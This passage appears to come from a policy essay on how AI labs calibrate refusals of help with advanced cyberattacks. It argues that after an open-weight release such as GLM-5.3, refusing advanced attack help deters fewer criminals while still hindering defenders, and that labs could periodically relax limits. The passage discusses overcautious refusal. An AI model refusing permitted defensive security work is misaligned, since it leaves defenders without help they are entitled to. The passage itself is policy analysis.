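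The balance also changes with each open release. After GLM-5.3 came out, refusing to help with an advanced attack stopped fewer criminals than it had in May 2026 but hindered defenders just as much. OpenAI or Anthropic could repeat the comparison whenever a strong open-weight model comes out, relax the limits on work the open model does equally well, and keep them for what only their newest models can do.
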